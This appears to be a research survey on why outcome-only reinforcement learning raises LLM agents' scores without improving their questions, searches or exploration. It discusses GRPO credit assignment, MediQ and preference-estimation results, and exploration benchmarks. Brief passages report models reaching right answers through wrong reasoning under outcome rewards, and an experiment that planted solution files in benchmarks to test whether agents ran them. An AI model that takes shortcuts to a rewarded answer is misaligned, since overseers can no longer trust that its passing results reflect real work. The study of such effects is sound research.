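# Why training language models on final rewards can raise performance without improving information seeking

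## Final rewards, credit and two kinds of exploration

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks and changing its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers increasingly use it to train language model agents, which work through a task in several steps. An agent might question a user, run a search or operate software, then read the result before acting again. The simplest way to train such an agent is to score only the final result of each attempt. Scores can then rise without the agent getting better at finding information. Most of the direct evidence on this pattern comes from open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

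### A diagnosis scored at the end

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns exam-style medical questions into a benchmark in which an assistant must question a patient before naming a diagnosis or treatment. The assistant starts with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint, while a second system holds the full record and plays the patient. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the assistant must pick one of four drugs. Her record also lists hopelessness, poor concentration and weight loss, which suggest something other than simple insomnia, but the assistant learns of these only if it asks.

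Models of the time struggled to ask good questions. Li and colleagues found that the models never asked anything unless the prompt offered the option. When the prompt told them to ask, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the same limited information.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, turned MediQ into a training task, and most of the terms used here come from their version. A *rollout* (or trajectory) is one complete attempt, from the opening description to the final choice among four hypotheses. A *turn* is one question and the patient's reply, and the agent has at most eight. The *outcome reward* is given only at the end and is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. A *process-level signal* would be any training signal attached to a step along the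 way, such as a bonus for a question that reveals a new symptom or a label for a repeated question.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps of a rollout deserve credit or blame for its result. This is already difficult when a single reward of 0 or 1 covers eight turns, and many agents run for much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent rollouts. It cites one software-engineering set-up in which rollouts average about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

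### From one score to a change in the weights

The standard tool is the policy gradient. "Policy" here just means the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions: given the history so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training samples some rollouts from the current policy. For every action in them, it computes the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. It then moves the weights in that direction if the action has earned credit and in the opposite direction if it has earned blame, by an amount proportional to the credit. As a formula,

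$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the average reward, $\tau$ for a rollout, $a_t$ for the action at turn $t$ and $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen before it. $A_t$ is the *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly training should make this action more or less likely. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, the advantage is the final reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it less noisy.

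This formula has no term for the patient's replies. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's weights. How informative a reply was can therefore affect the update only through what the agent does next and the final score.

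Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, gets its baseline by comparison. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With outcome rewards, every token in the rollout gets this same advantage, whether it belongs to a question or to the diagnosis. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither affects how the advantage is calculated.

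If two of eight rollouts of the insomnia case end in the right answer, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight values sum to zero. These figures treat the eight rollouts as the whole population. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation, and the sample version (dividing by seven) gives about +1.62 and −0.54. Some accounts, including Zhang's, write GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.

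The same arithmetic for other groups of eight looks like this:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

If every rollout in a group fails, or every rollout succeeds, the rewards are all the same and the group contributes nothing through the advantage. Groups in which nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed get extra weight, because their standard deviation is small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this weighting among the method's biases. Group size also matters, and it varies a lot in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, while Zou and colleagues used three in their GRPO runs.

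The other common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a value function alongside the agent to estimate the final reward from any point in a rollout. Its advantage compares the result with that estimate, so different steps of one rollout can receive different credit, to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

Under these formulas, outcome rewards can in principle teach a model to ask better questions. If a question raises the chance of a correct diagnosis, rollouts that contain it will succeed more often than rollouts that don't, so its advantage will be positive on average. Most of the disagreement is about whether that advantage is large and steady enough for a model to learn from.

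### Hidden states and two skills

Much of the early success of this kind of training came on problems where the prompt contains everything the model needs. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes that setting as a single-step decision process, in which the prompt is the entire state and the episode ends after the model responds once. The paper instead models an agent's task as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only observations, not the state of the world itself. These observations depend on that state and, in tasks like MediQ, on what the agent has just done.

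For the medical assistant, the hidden state is the correct hypothesis. It stays fixed throughout the conversation, and asking about it doesn't change the patient, so a question's only value is the reply. In other tasks, the same action can both acquire information and change the environment. Opening a drawer in a simulated kitchen, for example, reveals what is inside and also leaves the drawer open. Zhang, Geng and colleagues count both effects among those an agent's actions can have. In either kind of task, the agent has to act in order to learn, and if it acts badly, it won't get the facts it lacks, however well it reasons.

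Zou and colleagues split the agent's job into two skills. *Action selection* is the choice of what to ask, search for or do next. *Belief tracking* is the updating of the agent's view of the task after each observation. They write the probability of a rollout of $H$ turns as

$$p(\tau)=p(b_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi^{\text{as}}(a_t\mid b_t)\;O(o_t\mid s^{*},a_t)\;\pi^{\text{bt}}(b_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t,o_t)$$

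Here $s^*$ is the hidden state, $b_t$ the agent's belief about it, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation. The factor $\pi^{\text{as}}$ is action selection, $\pi^{\text{bt}}$ is belief tracking, and $O$ is the environment's part, which training does not change.

Either skill can fail without the other. Suppose the patient's symptoms are caused by isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug that can damage the nerves and the liver. An agent that never asks about medication has failed at action selection, even if it reasons flawlessly about the replies it does get. If it asks, learns of the isoniazid and still favours its first guess, it has failed at belief tracking.

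This division and the belief $b_t$ are both devices for analysis. The agent is one model with one set of weights, so an update meant for one skill can alter the other. Zou and colleagues do not claim to read $b_t$ out of the network, but they can observe what the agent reports. Their prompt makes it alternate between asking one question and writing down four numbers between 0 and 1, which represent its current support for each hypothesis and all start at 0.5. These numbers may not match whatever inside the model drives its next question.

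### Two meanings of "exploration"

Papers in this area use "exploration" for two things that can vary independently, and some of these papers seem to contradict each other only because they use the word differently.

One kind of exploration is *information seeking*, which means using actions within an attempt, such as questions, searches and inspections, to learn something. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) study it in a pure form in *Look Before You Leap*. They put an agent into a text-based simulation, such as a household, with no task and up to 100 steps, and tell it to find out what it can. For each environment, they list checkpoints, which are objects, places and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover. Their measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the fraction of these checkpoints that the agent reaches in a single rollout. An agent can score well without ever completing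 a task.

The other meaning is *training-time exploration*, the variety among the rollouts sampled during training. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the word in this sense in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*. Their main experiments use competition mathematics, where the problem statement leaves nothing to look up. They measure exploration by whether any of many attempts succeeds, and by the entropy of the model's word choices, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also treats the diversity of a model's responses as a sign of exploration.

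Information seeking and training-time exploration can vary independently. If eight rollouts of the medical task all ask the same three excellent questions, information seeking is strong but there is almost no training-time exploration. If each rollout instead asks a different set of pointless questions, there is plenty of training-time exploration but little information seeking. Some methods combine elements of both. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests a small bonus for any rollout that retrieves a set of pages not yet seen in the current training batch. This rewards variety between rollouts, but measures it by the pages their searches retrieve.

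The two kinds of exploration depend on each other during training. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct line of reasoning only if the model sometimes samples it. Likewise, if the model never asks about medication in any rollout, neither a final reward nor an intermediate one can credit that question. A lack of variety among rollouts is therefore one possible reason why information seeking fails to improve, but it is not the same as poor information seeking.

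### What pass@k measures

The usual yardstick for training-time exploration is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Draw $n\ge k$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ that succeed, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

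then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of $k$ attempts out of the $n$ contains no success. With the eight rollouts from before and two successes, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. (Plugging the success rate into $1-(1-0.25)^4$ would give 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.)

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes pass@1 as reliability and pass@k as coverage. Coverage benefits from variety. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 in a 679-million-parameter code model. Training can also move the two measures in different directions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets a rise in pass@1 with no rise at large $k$ as a sign that training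 has mostly shifted probability among solutions the model could already reach.

Pass@k therefore reflects training-time exploration, though imperfectly, since a model that always gives the same right answer also scores 1. It is a very poor measure of information seeking. An agent that asks the patient nothing and picks one of four diagnoses at random has a pass@1 of 0.25, but its pass@8 is $1-0.75^8\approx 0.90$. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k gives credit for right answers without valid reasoning. They checked a sample of their mathematics outputs by hand and found sound reasoning behind most of the correct answers, but that finding does not carry over to tasks with four options.

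Zhai and colleagues make the related objection that, for agents, pass@k treats each attempt as a black box with a fixed budget of interaction. They add a second variable, $T$, for the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each attempt. Their example is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so an agent limited to one search per attempt cannot look up the answer, however many times it tries. Varying $T$ shows how much the agent gains from longer interaction on a task, but not whether its searches were good.

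### What "decoupling" claims

*Decoupling* means that task reward improves during a training run while information seeking stays level or declines. Each finding of decoupling applies to a particular model, task and measure of information seeking. Zou and colleagues use the word for runs in which reward rose but the questions did not improve. Ye and colleagues use it differently, for a practice they recommend in which the agent gathers information in a separate phase before starting its task.

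The gain in reward can be real even if information seeking has not improved. An agent can score higher because it makes better use of the replies it already gets, which is an improvement in belief tracking. It can also score higher because it has become better at guessing from the opening description. That may be good performance on the benchmark, and it becomes a worry mainly when the agent moves to cases where the opening description is not enough.

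Decoupling also doesn't mean that outcome rewards can never improve information seeking, or that the agent has stopped looking for information. Zhai and colleagues report that outcome rewards enlarged the set of search questions a 7-billion-parameter model could solve. They attribute the gain mainly to how the agent used the pages it found, and much less to what it searched for. Their result is evidence against general pessimism about outcome rewards, but it has little bearing on decoupling itself. Pass@k results for mathematics don't settle whether outcome rewards can improve information seeking either, because they measure coverage in a setting where the model has no way to ask for information. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that trained models remain within the limits of their base models, and it suggests the absence of multi-turn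 interaction as one possible reason.

Observing decoupling also doesn't show what causes it. One of several possible explanations is *information self-locking*, the hypothesis that weak action selection and weak belief tracking keep each other from improving. Evidence that the two curves diverge does not by itself support this hypothesis.

Whether reward and information seeking look decoupled depends partly on how information seeking is measured. Suppose the measure counts new facts per turn. Before training, an agent asks six questions, each of which reveals one new fact that hardly bears on the diagnosis. After training, it asks two, each of which reveals one decisive fact. The agent averages one new fact per turn both times, so if the reward has risen, the run looks decoupled even though the questions are much better. A flat curve is also unsurprising if the agent was already asking nearly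 the best available questions before training. To show a failure to learn, an experiment needs some evidence that better questions were available and would have helped.

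## Measurements of rising scores without better information seeking

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Researchers found something similar to decoupling early on in mathematics, where a model has nothing to look up. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For the outcome-based version, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right number, regardless of the steps. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

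The two versions got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version. The *trace error*, which is the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step in the reasoning, was 19.8% for the outcome-based version and 11.4% for the process-based one. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled this for two days and correctly answered 12.

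The trace error rates are noisy. They are 7.9% and 4.8% if only mistakes marked by both raters count, and 31.7% and 18.0% if mistakes marked by either rater count. The same version has the higher rate under both counts, but the two versions also had different starting points, since the outcome-based one began with only five worked examples. A third version, which received outcome training after imitation training, allows a better before-and-after comparison. Its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a statistically insignificant change.

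Uesato and colleagues expected the problem to be mild in mathematics, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They also found that outcome labels contain much information about the steps. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Training the solver on these predictions instead of directly on the final answer cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Both solvers also used a reward model to choose among sampled solutions.

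Later results are mixed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points and checked whether its answer changed. An answer that hardly changes was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks with outcome rewards. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 tasks and rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if its reasoning and answer are both correct. This stricter score rose under outcome-only training for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Both findings could well be right. Yu and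 colleagues found that on the tasks where reasoning ended up mattering least, a model trained to answer immediately gained about as much accuracy, so outcome rewards gave little incentive to improve the reasoning there.

### Questions and beliefs in two dialogue tasks

Zou and colleagues looked for a similar gap in tasks where the agent has to ask for the information it needs. They used the medical task MediQ and *preference estimation*, in which an agent tries to work out how much a user cares about each of several film attributes. The agent can see every film's score on every attribute. On each turn, it picks two films and two or three attributes, and a simulated user says which film is better on those attributes alone. After at most ten turns, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its estimate of the user's preferences is noticeably more accurate than its starting guess, and 0 otherwise.

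Some of these comparisons are a waste of a turn. Suppose film A scores 0.8 for comedy and 0.3 for action, while film B scores 0.4 and 0.7. The user's choice then reveals which attribute matters more to them. If A beats B on both, anyone who likes comedy and action will pick A, and the agent learns nothing. Zou and colleagues therefore give a turn an action-selection score of 1 if each film beats the other on at least one of the chosen attributes, and 0 if not. They measure belief tracking by the change in similarity between the agent's estimate $\mathbf{w}_t$ and the user's true preferences $\mathbf{w}^*$:

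$$\mathrm{BT}_t=\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{w}_{t+1},\mathbf{w}^*)-\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{w}_t,\mathbf{w}^*)$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which depends on the relative sizes of the weights and ignores their overall scale.

For MediQ, the action-selection score is the number of clinical facts in the patient's reply that no earlier reply had revealed. The belief-tracking score is the change in the margin between the agent's support for the correct diagnosis and its support for the strongest rival. For example, if an agent starts with 0.5 on all four options and a reply leads it to raise only the correct one to 0.7, the margin grows from 0 to 0.2, so the belief-tracking score for that turn is +0.2.

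Zou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and outcome rewards for 200 steps. Success on held-out test cases rose from 15% to 24% in preference estimation with two attributes, and from 39% to 50.5% in MediQ. Belief tracking improved only slightly during training. Action selection did not improve in either task, and in places it got worse. This is the clearest form of decoupling, and they explain it by information self-locking.

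Their results for a second model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, show that reward did not rise everywhere. FloDial, in the last two rows of the table, is a set of troubleshooting dialogues.

| Success on test cases (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation, two attributes | 15.0 → 24.0 | 18.0 → 27.3 |
| Preference estimation, three attributes | 10.0 → 18.3 | 12.3 → 11.0 |
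| MediQ | 39.0 → 50.5 | 35.3 → 63.5 |
| FloDial, easy | 24.3 → 37.3 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 13.3 → 21.3 | 17.3 → 31.0 |

With three attributes, Llama's reward did not rise, so those results are a failure to learn rather than a case of reward rising without better questions. Llama's gain of 28 points on MediQ is the largest in the table, but Zou and colleagues plot the two skills only for Qwen2.5-7B, so their data don't show whether Llama's questions improved.

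Better questions were available in preference estimation, so a flat curve there counts as a failure to learn. When the researchers added step-level hints about both the questions and the belief updates, Qwen2.5-7B reached an action-selection score of 0.834 in the three-attribute version, compared with 0.049 with outcome rewards alone. Its success rate was 80.3%, compared with 18.3%. The hints about questions favour almost exactly what the action-selection score measures, so part of the difference in that score is to be expected. This doesn't apply to the success rate, which reached 32.0% with hints about the questions alone.

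The evidence is weaker for MediQ. The same hints raised the action-selection score from 0.222 to 0.539, but when Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the questions against a separate rubric, the score was 0.275 without hints and only 0.335 with them. GPT-5's grades for belief tracking differed much more, at 0.355 without hints and 0.666 with them. Much of what the medical agent had failed to learn may therefore have been how to use the replies. GPT-5 also graded only fully trained agents, so its grades don't confirm that question quality stayed flat during training.

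Studies of search and long documents report similar results. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) describes search agents trained with outcome rewards as becoming more accurate without basing their correct answers on retrieved evidence any more often. *LongRLVR* (2026) reports that when only the final answer is rewarded, a model's recall of the passages it needs from a long text stops improving. Those passages are already in the prompt, so this result concerns selecting evidence more than searching for it.

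### Exploring with no task to complete

Ye and colleagues removed the task and measured Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, the fraction of an environment's checkpoints that an agent reaches. A program lists the checkpoints from the simulator's internal state. They score coverage by text matching, without a language model as judge. For example, a place counts once the agent receives its description, and an action counts once the agent carries it out successfully.

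The researchers tested each model in three text simulations: ALFWorld (a household), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and TextCraft (crafting items from recipes the agent has to discover). They prompted the agent to explore systematically for up to 100 steps and let it stop once it judged it had explored enough. The table gives coverage, with the average number of steps in brackets. "Task-only GRPO" means training with a reward only for completing tasks.

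| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% (36.8) | 32.1% (63.4) | 15.2% (50.8) | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task-only GRPO | 11.2% (11.8) | 15.4% (7.4) | 11.3% (8.7) | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% (19.2) | 29.3% (87.8) | 20.6% (21.9) | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, task-only GRPO | 32.8% (35.5) | 12.9% (43.4) | 10.8% (14.5) | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% (22.5) | 33.7% (97.5) | 22.1% (65.9) | 30.9% |
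| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% (24.8) | 38.7% (50.8) | 57.6% (31.4) | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% (61.9) | 89.3% (97.8) | 82.5% (97.3) | 89.5% |

Task-only GRPO lowered coverage for both models in all three environments. Averaged across the environments, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, while its task success rose from 23.4% to 73.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage nearly halved, while its task success rose from 24.9% to 68.4%.

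GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are closed models from 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. Their scores are weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning, because they differ from the small models in size, data and much else. But Claude's 89.5% shows that an agent could reach most of the checkpoints with the same prompt and step limit.

Much of the fall in coverage probably comes from agents that stop early. After training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 7.4 steps in ScienceWorld, down from 63.4, but still reached about half as many checkpoints as before. Its coverage per step rose, although this measure favors short runs because the first few steps in a new place tend to reveal the most. In one transcript, a task-trained agent looked around a bedroom once, typed "done", and then wrote that it needed to explore further. An agent that has been given only tasks for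 hundreds of training steps may not have learned what to do without one. The one clear exception is Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, which took nearly twice as many steps after training. Its coverage still fell by just under three points, which early stopping can't explain.

A further experiment tested whether the models' exploration was useful to another agent. Each model summarised what it had found, and an untrained Qwen3-4B then attempted tasks with that summary in its prompt. Claude's summaries raised its success rate by 8.6 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 2.0, while summaries from all the small models lowered it. Those from Qwen3-4B lowered it by 2.2 points before task-only training and by only 0.8 afterwards. This model's exploration was therefore unhelpful to another agent even before training, and it did not become less useful when the model's coverage fell.

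Ye and colleagues offer some evidence, from failed attempts, on whether task-only training also reduces information seeking while an agent is working on a task. The task-trained agent had an information-seeking rate of 1.0%, repeated actions at a rate of 63.4% and never recovered from an error. Adding rewards for coverage during training raised information seeking to 7.5% and error recovery to 20.1%, and lowered repetition to 24.9%. But they give no figures for the model before training, so it isn't clear that task rewards made these habits worse.

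*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents before and after training by placing both versions in identical situations and rating the next action of each. Training did not consistently improve individual actions and sometimes made them worse. The trained agents did better mainly in situations that followed an error. This seems to conflict with the recovery rate of zero that Ye and colleagues found, but they looked only at failures, so their sample excluded agents that recovered and went on to succeed. The ratings also cover all kinds of actions, so they are only indirect evidence about information seeking.

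### Solutions left in plain sight

Finding information helps an agent only if the agent uses it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they find by planting complete solutions in three agent benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), they left a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld (everyday chores such as managing email and calendars), they added a command to the help page, described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often the solution appeared in something the agent had read, and how often the agent then opened, ran or requested it.

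Their models were much larger than those in the training experiments above: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A Reasoning. The ranges below cover all three models.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Gain in gpt-oss-120b's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
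| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 11.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 1.0 points |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 2.6 points |

In AppWorld, every model saw the solution command in over 90% of runs and used it in under 7%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 97.5% and 0.5%.

These experiments do not isolate reinforcement learning, because the only training that Engländer and colleagues varied was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates selected examples. They fine-tuned Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld tasks or on a broader set of terminal tasks, then tested both versions on AppWorld with the solution planted. The version trained on AppWorld completed more tasks (44.2% against 34.5%) and used the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). This apparent decoupling came from imitating a narrower set of examples. They suspect that reinforcement learning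 strengthens the same habit, but they did not test this.

Ignoring a planted solution is also not clearly a fault. A person who found the answer key during an exam should leave it alone, and an agent that runs any file with a promising name would be easy to trick. If agents were ignoring planted solutions for reasons like these, a low rate of use would reflect good judgment.

Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify why agents that saw the solution had not used it, based on the reasoning the agents wrote after each sighting. For gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, it attributed no case on any benchmark to suspicion of a trap. A stated preference for working the problem out independently accounted for at most 4.9% of cases. For both models, the reasoning did not mention the solution in over 96% of cases on SWE-Bench Verified. They also found that the file name made little difference on Terminal-Bench,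 where agents used the solution about as often when it was in a README file.

The agents were also capable of using the solutions. When gpt-oss-120b found a solution on Terminal-Bench, a message asking it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised its rate of use from 37% to 53%. With task instructions to find and run the file, it did so 95% of the time and completed 82% of the tasks. Among runs where the model saw the solution, it used it in 18% at the lowest reasoning budget and 46% at the highest, which makes deliberate restraint an unlikely explanation.

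Together these checks make suspicion an unlikely explanation, but they depend heavily on what the agents wrote down, and the findings of Yu and colleagues give reason to doubt that written reasoning fully records how a model decides. "Failed to notice" is also too strong for some cases. In 45% of the Terminal-Bench cases where gpt-oss-120b left a solution unused, it mentioned the solution in its reasoning but moved on without planning to look at it. The prompt that led to the most use of planted solutions told the agent to investigate every file it found. That prompt also gave the best results on Terminal-Bench with nothing planted (44.5%, against 40.0% for the basic prompt), which is the best argument that leaving solutions unused reflects a real weakness. A cleaner test would plant something that an agent is clearly free to use, such as a note that a setting has changed.

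### What each measure captures and misses

| Measure | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace error | Wrong steps behind right answers | Whether the model relied on the steps it wrote |
| Action selection in preference estimation | Whether the agent could have predicted the reply | Repeats of an earlier comparison, and how much a reply narrows things down |
| Action selection in MediQ | New facts per question | Whether the facts bear on the diagnosis |
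| Belief tracking in both tasks | Movement of the agent's stated estimate towards the truth | Whether a poor score is due to poor updating or to uninformative replies |
| Exploration Checkpoint Coverage | Breadth of discovery, by a fixed rule | Relevance to any task, and what the agent does with its discoveries |
| Use of planted solutions | Follow-up on something unexpected and obviously useful | Response to subtler clues, and the agent's reasons for holding back |

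The limitation of the belief-tracking scores matters most for the theory of self-locking, which treats belief tracking as a separate skill. An agent that asks only pointless questions will score near zero on belief tracking even if it would have used a good reply perfectly. Low scores on both asking questions and tracking beliefs are therefore weaker evidence of two separate deficits than they appear to be.

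Counting questions or searches is simpler than any of these measures, but it can be badly misleading. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares different agents on the same questions. On questions that only some agents answered correctly, those agents made 14 fewer searches on average than the others, but their recall of the key evidence was 54 percentage points higher. An agent that makes fewer searches as training proceeds may therefore be getting better at searching.

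Two newer benchmarks avoid some of these problems by fixing in advance what there is to learn. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gives a model a problem with certain variables missing and checks whether it asks for them, how many turns it takes, and whether it stops once it has enough to work out the answer. This measures both relevance and efficiency, but it requires knowing exactly what is missing, which is seldom possible with a real patient. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests what an agent knows about its environment and finds that agents are limited more by too little exploration than by trouble recalling what they have seen.

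## How one final reward is spread over many steps

One proposed cause of decoupling is the way training assigns credit. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The medical agent's question about the patient's mood, its question about her holidays and its final choice of drug therefore all become more likely if the choice was right, and less likely if it was wrong.

*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single final reward can misjudge a search agent's individual steps. Training discourages a successful search if the agent finds the decisive page but then misstates the answer, and it reinforces a repeated search if the agent then answers correctly from memory. Credit assignment becomes less precise as rollouts get longer. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn,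 and training penalises that call no more than the dozens of good actions that follow.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using up to three Wikipedia searches. Training the smaller model with GRPO and outcome rewards raised its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 21.8% to 37.2%, but it also raised the share of attempts with a repeated query from 23.9% to 42.4%. The trained model made 3.0 searches per question instead of 2.3, which could explain part of the increase in repetition. However, a version that received extra reward for finding new evidence also made 3.0 searches and repeated a query in only 24.8% of attempts. The 7B model seldom repeated queries under any training method, so the problem may be limited to weaker models.

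### A useful question in six rollouts out of eight

In the insomnia example, the two successful rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Suppose that six of the eight rollouts include the useful question about the patient's mood, and that both successes are among those six. The question's average credit is then

$$\frac{2(1.73)+4(-0.58)}{6}\approx +0.19$$

The two rollouts without the question get −0.58 each. So the direction is right, and training favours asking about mood over not asking.

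However, the signal is small compared with the variation between rollouts, since the standard deviation of the credit across the six is about 1.09, more than five times the average. In four of the six rollouts, training makes the agent less likely to ask the useful question.

A useless question can look just as good by luck. Suppose the agent asks about holidays in six of the eight rollouts, chosen at random. There is a 15/28 chance, or about 54%, that both successes fall among those six, and then the holiday question also gets +0.19. The two questions can't be told apart from one group. Over many groups, the holiday question's credit averages out to zero, while the mood question's stays positive.

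The number of groups needed depends on how much the question helps. If it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 20% to 30%, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 150 rollouts with the question and 150 without it, or about 37 groups of eight. This is only a rough guide, because training changes the weights before the difference is statistically significant, and what a model learns from one patient may carry over to others. But the same batches also contain many other questions, each of which may be rewarded or penalized by chance.

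### Why credit can be right on average and still teach slowly

In the policy gradient, the correct measure of an action is the average final reward over everything that might follow it. The final reward from a single rollout is an unbiased but noisy estimate of that average, because it reflects only one randomly sampled continuation.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that when several rollouts in a group begin with the same text, GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with step-level rewards. The reward for a shared opening is the mean outcome of the rollouts that share it. If all six rollouts open with the mood question, word for word, the implied reward for that question is 2/6. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives +0.19 again.

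Once a rollout's text differs from all the others, the implied reward for each later step is just that rollout's own result. Rollouts usually diverge early when agents phrase their questions freely and get different replies, so the implied reward for most of their later questions comes from a single rollout.

Final results also carry less information about individual steps in some tasks than in others. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that write out their thoughts about a piece of reasoning and then predict whether its outcome is correct. It proves a lower bound on how much those thoughts must reveal about the correctness of individual steps. The bound is strong when the steps largely determine the outcome and weakens as they determine it less. Steps determine the outcome less in the medical task than in mathematics, because a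 model can ask excellent questions and still give the wrong diagnosis, or guess correctly among four options without asking any.

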